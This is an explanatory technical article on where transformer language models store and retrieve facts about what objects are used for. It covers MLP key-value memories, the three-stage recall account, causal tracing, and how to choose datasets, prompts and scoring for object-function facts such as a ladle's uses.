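# Where transformers store and retrieve facts about what objects are used for

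## What an object-function fact is and how a transformer recalls facts

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After training on a large body of text, it can usually complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "A ladle is used for" with "serving soup". Both facts come from the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Since about 2020, researchers have been trying to work out which parameters matter for which facts, and what steps lead from the prompt to the answer.

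Each of these facts has three parts: a subject (the tower, the ladle), a relation (in the city of, used for) and an answer. The fact about the tower is an encyclopedic fact, meaning that its subject is a named entity and only one answer is right. The fact about the ladle is an object-function fact, which links a kind of thing to what people typically use it for. Most research on recall has dealt with encyclopedic facts, partly because a single right answer makes scoring easy. The standard account of recall is therefore based on encyclopedic facts, and it is much less clear whether it also covers object-function facts.

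### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model behind much of the early work, has about 50,000 of them. Names often fall into several pieces ("Pietro Mennea", the sprinter, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea"), while a common word is often a single token. Each token starts out as a vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers: 48 in the largest GPT-2, and 28 in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state. Every layer updates it by addition:

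$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP (feed-forward) layer adds. Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a weighted mix of the hidden states at the current and earlier positions, while the MLP layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores the final position's hidden state against every vocabulary entry and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

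Since a token cannot attend to later tokens, the hidden state at "ladle" is the same whether "A ladle" is followed by "is used for" or "is made of". So if later positions get the ladle's use from that hidden state, the model must have put it there without any influence from the relation.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

About two thirds of a transformer's parameters sit in its MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a non-linear function $f$ in between. Treat the rows of the first matrix as keys $k_i$ and the rows of the second as values $v_i$, and the layer's output for an input vector $x$ (leaving out bias terms) is

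$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The better a key matches the input, the larger its coefficient. The layer multiplies each value vector by its key's coefficient and adds up the results. To use invented numbers, if the input is the hidden state at "ladle", a key that responds to kitchen utensils might have a coefficient of 2.0, a key that responds to nouns after "a" might have 0.5, and most keys would have 0. The layer would then add twice the first value vector and half the second to the hidden state. If the first value vector points towards words such as "soup" and "pour", adding it moves the hidden state towards those words.

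Geva and colleagues studied what keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 training prefixes with the highest coefficients for each key. Graduate students looked for patterns in these prefixes and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, most patterns were shallow, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, they were more often topical, such as text about television shows. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of values had a top word that matched the word following their key's highest-coefficient prefix, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

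That is far above chance, but most single memories still do not point to an answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its memories. So the key-value view gives no reason to expect a single "ladle neuron". The experiment studied patterns in text generally and did not test encyclopedic facts or object uses. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the decomposition. It starts from the same sum, biases included, and compares the result with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-describe hidden states as combinations of a few active features.

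### The three-stage account of recall

The key-value view describes a single layer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the whole process from subject to answer in GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 encyclopedic prompts that it completed correctly. They describe three stages.

The early MLP layers enrich the last token of the subject with information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted hidden states into rankings over the vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2, the share was 4.1% for the averaged embedding of the subject's tokens and rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last subject position. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention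 in the same layers cut it by less than 30%. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Chromecast is the closest published example to a household object, and GPT-J's hidden state for it ranked "device", "Audio", "video" and "HDMI" highly. This hints that enrichment includes what a product does, although Chromecast is still a brand name.

Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the final position, followed by information about the subject. To find when each arrives, the researchers stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens across a window of neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to tokens outside the subject lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers.

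In the upper layers, attention extracts the answer from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The answer's average rank in the subject's own hidden state was about 1,000, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word. In 30.2% of these extraction events, the weights of at least one head, read on their own, already linked a subject token to the answer, so some of the model's knowledge about subjects seems to be stored in attention weights.

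On this account, the early MLP layers enrich the hidden state at "ladle" with related content, such as kitchen, metal, handle, soup and pour. The words "is used for" shape the hidden state at "for", and attention heads in higher layers then extract "serving" from the ladle-related content. The 2023 experiments don't directly support this description because they included no prompts of this kind. Their measure of enrichment is also loose, since it counts words that occur near the subject in Wikipedia whether or not they state a fact about it. In addition, ranking the vocabulary from an early hidden state only approximates what that state encodes.

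Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general outline but complicates the details. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied hidden states from one prompt into another in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. If copying the final-token state from a prompt about France's language into a prompt about France's capital makes the model answer "French", the relation already controls the output at that layer. The relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the entity did. Information about the entity was already present at its own token in early layers, where swapping that token's hidden state changed the answer 90–100% of the time, compared with about 2.4% for the final token's. Agarwal's eight prompt types include plurals, opposites and comparatives, so this order does not depend on proper names, but none of them covers what an object is used for.

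It is less settled which component does the enriching. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the early-MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen. Restoring those attention layers had a large effect, while severing them had almost none. The results agreed only after a stronger intervention that zeroed the layers' outputs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the MLP account, placing encyclopedic recall in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token even in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

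Enrichment is also spread across scattered layers rather than confined to a single early block. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject's hidden state must pass through for the model to answer correctly. They fed all the remaining layers the hidden states of a different entity, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel for the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and checked whether the model still predicted "German". For most facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the smallest set contained several layers, which were often not adjacent, and a second, deeper set also sufficed. These too are encyclopedic facts, so finding a scattered pattern for what ladles are used for would not by itself show that models retrieve object-function facts differently.

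### Three meanings of "stored"

A sentence such as "the model stores this fact in layer 17" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It can mean that the fact is present in a hidden state. Reading "soup" off the hidden state at "ladle" shows presence. But ladles and soup occur together in text so often that "soup" might be there through association alone, and the model might produce its answer without using it. The 2023 enrichment measurements are also evidence of presence.

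It can mean that the model causally uses that state or component. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the state or swapping it for another, to see whether the answer changes. The attention-blocking experiments do this, as does causal tracing, which restores single hidden states in a damaged run. A fact counts as localized when a small, identifiable set of layers, positions or neurons has most of the causal effect on its recall. Agarwal's results show that information can be present well before the model uses it, since the entity is available many layers before it controls the final position.

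It can also mean that rewriting the weights at that place changes the fact. A successful edit shows that changing those weights can change the answer, but not that the fact was stored there. Hochman and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the known mismatch between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where edits work best. If the subject has to go through several transformations, an edit at any necessary one can change the outcome, wherever the knowledge is stored. They had not tested this explanation by editing.

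All three claims also depend on how the question is asked. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, compared formats such as open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true/false for the same encyclopedic facts. For each pairing of a fact with a format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons whose removal would ruin accuracy on that pairing alone. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removal cut accuracy by 29–89% on the target format and by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. Because the search selects for this separation, the result shows that separable sets exist, but not how much the formats share in normal operation. The behaviour of OLMo-3-7B during training also suggests separation. In 47.9% of testable cases, a fact that the model already retrieved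 in one format did not appear when expected in another format at which the model was competent.

This is a practical problem for object-function facts because much of the work on commonsense uses true/false judgements, while much of that on encyclopedic facts uses sentence completion. A difference in their results could come from the kind of fact or the kind of question.

### Why uses might behave differently

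Facts about what objects are used for differ from encyclopedic facts in at least five ways. Several of these differences would make a fact's causal effect look more spread out, so a spread-out effect alone does little to show which difference caused it. A result that only one of the differences would produce is more informative. The predictions below are inferences from the cited studies, none of which tested them on object uses.

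The subject of an object-function fact is a common noun such as "ladle", and much of the word's meaning is what the object does. A name like "Eiffel Tower", by contrast, is several tokens that early layers must combine before any fact about the tower can attach to it. If this difference matters, the object's use should already show in the embedding or after the first layer or two, and cancelling the early MLP layers should do less damage to "A ladle is used for" than to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Geva and colleagues found a low share of related words in the embeddings of names, which gives a baseline for comparison. Agarwal's common-word prompts suggest that the order of events, relation before entity, would stay the same, though the task in those prompts, forming a plural, is closer to grammar than to knowledge about things.

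An object can also have several correct uses, as a ladle can serve soup, pour batter or skim fat. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) similarly contrast the Eiffel Tower, which is in one city, with an apple, which can be green, red or yellow. They avoided the problem of multiple answers by having GPT-2 judge whole statements true or false, so their evidence is about plausibility rather than uses. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that models answering encyclopedic questions with many answers, such as the cities of a country, first recall all the answers and then suppress the ones already given. If uses work the same way, the effect on any single answer will look weak, but summing the probability over all acceptable answers should restore it to the strength seen for encyclopedic facts. An edit that replaces "serving soup" should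 leave "pouring batter" intact. The breadth of the relation may also matter. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) links the range of answers a relation allows to how strongly its features concentrate in individual attention heads. "Used for" allows a very wide range, so if broader relations are less concentrated, no small group of heads should account for its recall.

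Answer length also complicates measurement. "Paris" is one word and "serving soup" is two, and the usual score, the probability of the first token, gives full credit for "serving" even if the model would have continued with "tea". *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) studies answers that average 16 tokens. It replaces probability with a similarity rating from two language models, and finds commonsense knowledge dispersed over MLP and attention layers. The dispersion was mainly in attention, while the MLP part still lay mostly in the early and middle layers, much as for encyclopedic facts. One of the 23 relations tested is "are used to", so this is some of the closest evidence available, but the paper gives no separate figure for that relation, and most of the data concerns what people want, feel or do next. The cause of the dispersion is unclear because the answers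 and the score both changed along with the kind of knowledge. If answer length is responsible, the dispersion should shrink when the test includes only uses that a single token can express, such as "cutting" for scissors.

What an object is used for can depend on the setting. A ladle serves soup in a kitchen but pours molten metal in a foundry. The closest study, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), examines facts whose answer depends on a year given in the prompt. In four open-weight models, the year changes the hidden state at the last subject token and also reaches the final position directly, where MLP layers use it to favor the right answer. The effects of these two routes add up, and both operate in most prompts. If object functions work the same way, then in "In a foundry, a ladle is used for", swapping in the "ladle" state from a kitchen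 sentence should move the answer only part of the way back to soup, and MLP layers at the final position should matter more than they do for a fact about the Eiffel Tower. If the setting comes after the object, as in "A ladle is used, in a foundry, for", only the second route is available, because attention cannot carry information from later words back to the subject.

The last difference, and perhaps the deepest, is that an object's use can be guessed from its properties or category. Someone who has never seen a ladle could guess its use from the deep bowl and long handle, or from the fact that it hangs among the kitchen spoons, whereas nobody can infer the Eiffel Tower's city from its shape. A model might also compute the use from properties and category each time instead of looking it up. It would then have no stored association between "ladle" and "serving soup" to find. The components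 that matter for ladles would also matter for scoops and dippers, and would respond to the bowl and handle more than to the word "ladle". The model should do nearly as well on an invented utensil that the prompt merely describes. An edit aimed at the ladle would either change the uses the model gives for similar objects or fail to hold once the prompt mentioned the ladle's shape. If the model instead stores the association, some components should be specific to the ladle, the model should do poorly on the invented utensil, and an edit should affect only the ladle and hold even when the prompt mentions its shape.

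## Choosing the facts, prompts and scores

Testing these predictions requires a list of things and their uses, a way of prompting for each use, and a rule for scoring the answers. A poor choice of any of these can create a difference in results between ladles and the Eiffel Tower that is unrelated to how the model stores facts, or hide a real difference in storage.

### Lists of uses

The usual starting point is ConceptNet, a public knowledge base of everyday facts, each stored as a subject, relation and answer. Its UsedFor relation links things to their uses. According to *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022), ConceptNet's contents come from crowdsourcing, experts and games designed to collect knowledge.

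In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned part of ConceptNet into a test for language models. The test belongs to LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a collection of fill-in-the-blank prompts. The researchers kept English facts with single-token answers, which left 11,458 facts across 16 relations, including UsedFor. For each fact, they searched Open Mind Common Sense, the collection of everyday sentences that ConceptNet grew from, for a sentence containing both the subject and the answer. They then blanked out the answer. One UsedFor prompt is "A pond is for ___", with "fish" as the right answer.

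This example shows a weakness in the data, since a pond is not a tool and "fish" is at best an odd way to name a use. The single-token rule also excludes answers such as "serving soup", and what counts as a single token varies between models. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), which used the mostly encyclopedic parts of LAMA, dropped about 15% of the prompts because their answers were not in RoBERTa's vocabulary, so its scores for RoBERTa and BERT come from slightly different sets of facts. LAMA's main encyclopedic prompts also share one template per relation, whereas the ConceptNet prompts are whatever sentences people happened to write, so a gap in scores between the two could come from the phrasing.

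A list of uses therefore needs cleaning by hand. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took uses from UsedFor and similar relations in a larger knowledge graph that includes ConceptNet. It removed entries that depended on circumstances ("being a gift"), were too general ("useful") or relied on a hidden mechanism, such as a microwave's heating. The first two filters suit any test set of uses, but research on storage would do better to keep the uses that rely on hidden mechanisms and analyse them separately. A microwave's outside gives little sign that it heats food, so a model that infers uses from visible properties should do worse on microwaves than on ladles.

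Two other datasets come from research on plausibility, where the task is to judge whether an event could happen. PEP3k has 3,062 statements, and 20 Questions (20Q) has 5,096, which crowd workers wrote while playing twenty questions. Gupta and colleagues give "soil absorbs oil" (true) and "tree kick ball" (false) as examples from PEP3k, and "sunglasses block sun" (true) and "furnishings make noise" (false) from 20Q. Of these, only the statement about sunglasses is close to an object-function fact. PEP3k also covers events that are possible but not necessarily common, whereas an object-function fact is about typical use. For example, someone could hammer a nail with a ladle, but this would not make hammering a ladle's function.

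The published scores on these datasets do not separate facts about uses from other commonsense facts. Petroni and colleagues average over all 16 ConceptNet relations, and Gupta and colleagues report results by dataset. These scores, like the pooled results of the 2024 study of free-text editing, are evidence about commonsense in general.

### Asking for the use, the thing or a verdict

The prompt "A ladle is used for" names an object, and the model completes the sentence with its use. This prompt is the closest match to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", so it allows the most direct comparison with research on encyclopedic facts. The object comes first, so the model can enrich its hidden state before the end of the prompt. However, many endings can be right, which led Gupta and colleagues to use true/false judgements instead.

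A researcher can also reverse the question, as in "To serve soup, people use a". This measures something different, because the strength of the link between an object and its use depends on the direction. Scissors are for cutting, but the first tool that comes to mind for cutting is probably a knife. A model that answers "knife" may still store the fact that scissors are for cutting. Common words also have an advantage, since "spoon" is far more frequent in text than "ladle". Because "ladle" does not appear in the prompt, there is no hidden state at that word to enrich, and any causal experiment would have to start from "serve soup" instead. LAMA never blanks out the subject, but the "task done by tool" relation in later work on linear maps runs from the task to the tool.

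The last option is to present a whole statement, such as "A ladle is used for serving soup", and have the model classify it as true or false. The model only has to recognise that the object and the use fit together. How hard this is depends on the false statements. A model could reject "A ladle is used for sweeping floors" just because ladles and floors rarely occur together in text. "A ladle is used for whisking eggs" is a better test, since ladles, whisking and eggs are all associated with cooking.

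Without training on the task, GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, correctly answered only 51.3% of the true/false questions in PEP3k and 51.9% in 20Q, where guessing gives about 50%. Gupta and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on statements from each dataset, which raised its accuracy to about 77% and 74%. They used these fine-tuned models for their main experiments and for the probe set they built to test edits. Some of the parameters that matter in a fine-tuned model may have learned the true/false task during that training, and may play little part when ordinary GPT-2 completes a sentence about a ladle.

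Elhelo and colleagues found separable components for different formats of the same encyclopedic fact, so a sensible precaution is to put the same ladle fact into all three forms and report each result separately.

### Scoring several right answers

Suppose a model assigns the following probabilities to the next word. The numbers are invented. The right-hand column uses a more general prompt and will serve as a baseline later.

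| Next word | "A ladle is used for" | "A kitchen utensil is used for" |
|---|---|---|
| serving | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| scooping | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| ladling | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| cooking | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| all other words | 0.35 | 0.58 |

If "serving" is the only accepted answer, the ladle fact scores 0.24. If the same model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.62 for the Eiffel Tower, it seems to know the tower's city much better than the ladle's use. But "scooping" and "ladling" are right too. The remedy is to choose a set $A$ of accepted answers in advance and add up their probabilities given the prompt $x$:

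$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid x)$$

With "serving", "scooping" and "ladling" in the set, the score is 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.60, almost the same as for the tower. "Cooking" is too general to include.

The difference matters even more when researchers intervene on the model. Suppose changing one hidden state lowers the probability of "serving" to 0.14 and raises that of "scooping" to 0.30. A score based on "serving" alone would show a large causal effect, but the summed score would stay at 0.60 because the model is as likely as before to give a correct use.

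LAMA's pond prompt shows the problem. The five likeliest answers from BERT-large, a 2018 model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, were swimming (log probability −1.3), fishing (−1.4), bathing (−2.0), fish (−2.8) and recreation (−3.1). Assuming natural logarithms, the official answer, "fish", had a probability of only about 0.06, while the five together had about 0.76. All five are reasonable things to do with a pond or keep in one. Petroni and colleagues partly correct for this by removing the other listed right answers before ranking the tested one. This works only as far as the list is complete, and it does not help in experiments that measure changes in probability.

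People do not fully agree on which answers belong in the set. Jiang and colleagues labelled every pairing of 454 things with 59 actions by whether the thing allows the action. When three new annotators relabelled 1,298 of these pairs, their majority vote matched the published label 85.2% of the time. Because roughly one label in seven is open to dispute, it makes sense to report results for both a strict set and a generous one. Encyclopedic facts need some of the same care. *KAMEL*, a benchmark built from Wikidata, accepts alternative names for an answer and includes relations with several right answers.

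Petroni and colleagues restricted LAMA to single-token answers because generating longer ones requires settings, such as how to adjust for length, that could obscure what the model knows. Many later experiments instead score only the first token of the answer. This is reasonable for "cutting", which already identifies the use, but risky if a tokenizer splits "ladling" into "lad" and "ling", because "lad" could also begin "ladder".

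The alternative is to score the whole phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If "soup" had a probability of 0.5 after "serving", then "serving soup" would score 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. This no longer gives credit for "serving tea". But longer phrases score lower just because they have more tokens, so the encyclopedic facts in the comparison should have answers of similar length. The accepted set also must not contain both "serving" and "serving soup", or the sum will count the same probability twice.

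### What counts as knowing a use

Research on recall usually starts with facts the model already gets right, because otherwise there is no successful recall to explain. Gupta and colleagues likewise used only correctly judged statements to choose which layers to edit. This filter can bias a study of uses. If researchers keep an object only when one listed answer is the model's most likely word, scissors will usually pass, but ladles will often fail because the model divides its probability among several uses. The remaining facts would then resemble encyclopedic ones, and researchers would find little difference between the two kinds because the filter had already removed it. Filtering on the summed probability of the listed answers avoids this.

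The main concern with true/false questions is lucky guessing, which could explain nearly all of the correct answers at 51.3% accuracy. Keeping only statements that the model judges correctly in several wordings would remove many lucky guesses, though not all, since a model that tends to answer "true" may do so in every wording.

The model can also be right without using the subject. To measure this, Petroni and colleagues calculated what a model would score if it always gave the most frequent answers for a relation. The score is precision at one, the share of prompts for which the right answer ranks first. On ConceptNet, this baseline scored 4.8% and BERT-large scored 19.2%. On T-REx, LAMA's main set of encyclopedic facts, the baseline scored 22.0% and BERT-large scored 32.3%. BERT-large therefore beat the baseline by more on ConceptNet (14.4 points) than on T-REx (10.3 points), despite its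 much lower raw score there. A test set of tools would need its own baseline. If "cutting" is right for 15 of 100 tools, a model can score 15% by answering "cutting" every time.

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) warns that tuning the prompt can introduce the same problem. An automated search for the best-scoring prompt may find one that favours the test's common answers, so the tuning should use facts and answers that differ from the test's. *KAMEL* similarly attributes some of the good results on earlier tests to educated guesses.

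The most important educated guess about an object's use is probably one based on its category. The right-hand column of the table provides a baseline for that guess. The three accepted answers total 0.12 after "A kitchen utensil is used for", compared with 0.60 for the ladle. On these invented numbers, the word "ladle" adds a lot beyond its category. The gap would not prove that the model stores the association directly, because the model might still work out the use from a ladle's shape.

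The tests should also rule out word association. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) created two altered versions of LAMA, including its ConceptNet part. One inserts a negation, and the other puts a misleading word such as "Talk?" before the statement. Equivalent prompts here would be "A ladle is not used for" and "Sweeping? A ladle is used for". If a model continues the first with "serving" or the second with "sweeping", its answer to the original prompt may come from how often words occur together.

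### Matching uses with encyclopedic facts

Even with good baselines, comparing a ladle's uses with a country's capital would be unfair, because the ladle has more right answers. LAMA's results show how much the number of right answers can matter even when every fact is encyclopedic. On T-REx, BERT-large scored 74.5% for one-to-one relations, such as capitals. For many-to-many relations, such as diplomatic relations between countries, it scored 24.3%, little better than the baseline of 22.0%. The one-to-one group contains only two relations and 937 facts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a study that compared uses with capitals could mistake the effect of having many answers for a difference between tools and named entities. It would be better to compare the ladle's uses with an encyclopedic fact that has several right answers, such as a country's neighbours, and score both by the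 same summed probability.

Word frequency needs matching too, and the answer's frequency may matter more than the subject's. On T-REx, Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better when the answer appeared more often in its training text, but not when the subject did. "Serving" and "cutting" are common words, so the encyclopedic facts compared with them should have common answers as well. BERT-large also did better when the subject's and answer's word vectors were more similar. This may give facts about uses an advantage, since words like "ladle" and "soup" are closely related in meaning.

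One difference that is harder to remove is the type of answer. *Entities as Experts* (2020) points out that the answers in LAMA's ConceptNet part are mostly ordinary words such as "fly", "cry" and "happy". One model in that study, trained with a focus on filling in names, did much better than BERT on two of LAMA's other parts and much worse on ConceptNet. A model's training can therefore affect its scores on the two kinds of fact differently, and matching individual facts will not correct for that. The best researchers can do is compare both kinds within the same model and avoid comparing scores across models.

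### Whether models know uses at all

This work is only worth doing if the model knows what objects are for. Much of the behavioural evidence concerns affordances. These are the actions an object makes possible for someone, and they need not be typical uses. For example, a shirt can dry wet feet, although that is not what shirts are for.

The psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson built a test around this distinction in 2000, and *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with transformers. In one of the 18 scenarios, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and needs to get dry, so he dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. Glenberg and Robertson chose the words so that an older statistical model rated shirts and glasses as equally unrelated to the scene. A model that still finds "shirt" more likely than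 "glasses" must have picked up something the older method missed. This reverses the question, since the scene supplies the purpose and the score depends on the object. Jones and colleagues controlled for word frequency.

BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, showed no reliable difference between shirts and glasses. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the unsuitable things lower probabilities (p = 0.003 on one measure and 0.010 on another), but it still fell well short of people. In ratings from 123 students of how sensible the sentences were, the best GPT-3 measure explained 13% of the variation, whereas whether the thing was suitable explained 34%. With only 18 scenarios, the null results for BERT and RoBERTa are weak evidence. GPT-3's success is also open to question, because the original scenarios may have been in its training data. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell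 (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, report that some listeners raised this concern when Glenberg and Cameron Jones presented the work, and that Jones replied that there was no way to know.

These results are weak evidence about typical uses, because the scenarios deliberately avoid them. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) concluded from over 200,000 new annotations that models of the time learned only associations that people had explicitly written down. People write down that ladles serve soup, so a model could fail the shirt test and still complete the ladle prompt. Jones and colleagues cite the same research as showing that BERT predicts which actions familiar things allow almost as well as people do.

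Later models do much better with unusual uses. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) gave people and models 20 tasks in which the normal tool was missing. In one task, the right replacement for a hammer was a saucepan, and the wrong options included a screwdriver, which is more strongly associated with hammers. When the prompt had GPT-4o assess each option before answering, it chose correctly 85% of the time, about the same as the 100 human participants. When it had to answer directly, it scored 12 to 14 points below them. GPT-3.5 did far worse. A second experiment added five options to each task, which made the tasks harder for both people and models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored well above chance.

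Step-by-step answers score better, but direct answers are more relevant to storage experiments that examine a single next-word prediction. When GPT-4o writes that a saucepan is heavy, solid and flat before choosing it, the choice depends on text the model has just produced, and an experiment on a single prediction would not capture that process.

Jiang and colleagues tested reasoning from properties by hiding the object's name. In each game, the model sees eight possible actions and can ask up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size or surface before picking the action the object allows. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The best model succeeded in 45.9% of the 1,009 games, compared with 12.5% expected from random guessing. People scored about 20 points higher than the best model.

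Part of this gap may come from poor questioning. The models often chose questions that barely narrowed the options, and a simple procedure that always chose the most informative question reached 51.2%. Missing knowledge also seems to contribute, since adding rules about which materials and shapes allow which actions raised the scores of open models by up to 15.2 points. The result makes it less likely that models work out every use from physical properties as reliably as people do. It does not show that they look up familiar uses instead, because a model might reason well from properties once it has the object's name. A more direct test would compare the same model's answers for a named ladle and for a utensil that the prompt only describes, with one set of accepted answers for both.

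## Finding the layers that matter with causal tracing

When a model correctly completes "A ladle is used for", its output doesn't show which layers supplied the answer. Causal tracing is a method for finding those layers by corrupting the prompt and then restoring the network's original activations one piece at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues used it to study encyclopedic facts in GPT-2 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Other researchers have since adapted it to commonsense judgements, relations and long answers.

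### Three runs of the model

The procedure puts the same prompt through the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "A ladle is used for". The researcher saves every hidden state and records the probability of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of "ladle" and lets the model carry on. The other words are intact, so the prompt still asks for a use, but the model has lost most of the information about whose use it is.
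3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts one saved hidden state back in its place, at one position and one layer. The rest of the computation proceeds from there.

Two differences summarise the results. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of it one restored state repairs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

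Researchers repeat this for every position and layer, then average over many facts. Suppose a 48-layer model gives the accepted uses of a ladle a summed probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so that the total effect is 0.50. Restoring single states might then give these invented results:

| Restored hidden state | Probability of accepted uses | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
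| "ladle", embedding | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "ladle", after layer 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "ladle", after layer 30 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| "used", after layer 5 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| "for", after layer 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The large effect at "for" is expected, because the model's answer is computed from the final position and most of the computation is done by layer 30. The result at "ladle" after layer 5 is more informative. Restoring "ladle" at layer 30 is too late, because the later positions have already used its corrupted states.

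The first row of the table can mislead anyone studying household objects. If "ladle" is a single token, restoring its embedding removes all the noise and makes the corrupted run identical to the clean one. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, regardless of what facts the model stores about ladles. For "Eiffel Tower", however, restoring the last token's embedding leaves the noise on the earlier tokens. A trace of whole hidden states will therefore tend to start higher for one-token nouns than for multi-token names, even if the model stores both kinds of fact in the same layers.

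### Separating MLP layers from attention

A hidden state contains everything that attention and the MLP layers have added so far, so restoring it does not show which of them matters. To separate the two, researchers can restore only what the MLP layers add, or only what attention adds. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports in its appendix that restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect, so it restores the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time.

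Severed tracing is another way to separate the effects of the MLP and attention layers. The researcher restores a clean hidden state at "ladle" as before, but freezes the outputs of the MLP layers at that position at their values from the corrupted run. The clean state can still affect later words through attention, but those MLP layers can no longer respond to it. In an invented example, restoring "ladle" after layer 5 has an indirect effect of 0.35 normally, 0.10 with the MLP layers frozen, and 0.33 with attention frozen instead. Most of the effect in this example depends on how later MLP layers process the clean state.

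### The result for encyclopedic facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 encyclopedic facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. The model gave the right token an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

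The results of severed tracing were consistent with this. When the MLP layers were frozen, clean states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention produced no such change. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. If so, the peak at layer 15 would be an average tendency rather than the place where a particular fact is stored.

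The researchers also added noise to the token after the subject, to test whether the effects appear at the last subject token only because the noise ends there. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the last subject token.

The overall pattern has held up in newer models, though the role of attention varies. Meng and colleagues found more early attention at the last subject token in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. They suggested that models with fewer layers have to combine the parts of a name more quickly. In 2025, Choe and colleagues tested 17 models on encyclopedic facts. They found that the early attention effect in Qwen-based models was heavily concentrated in the fourth layer, while in GPT and LLaMA models the effects of both attention and MLP layers were spread more evenly.

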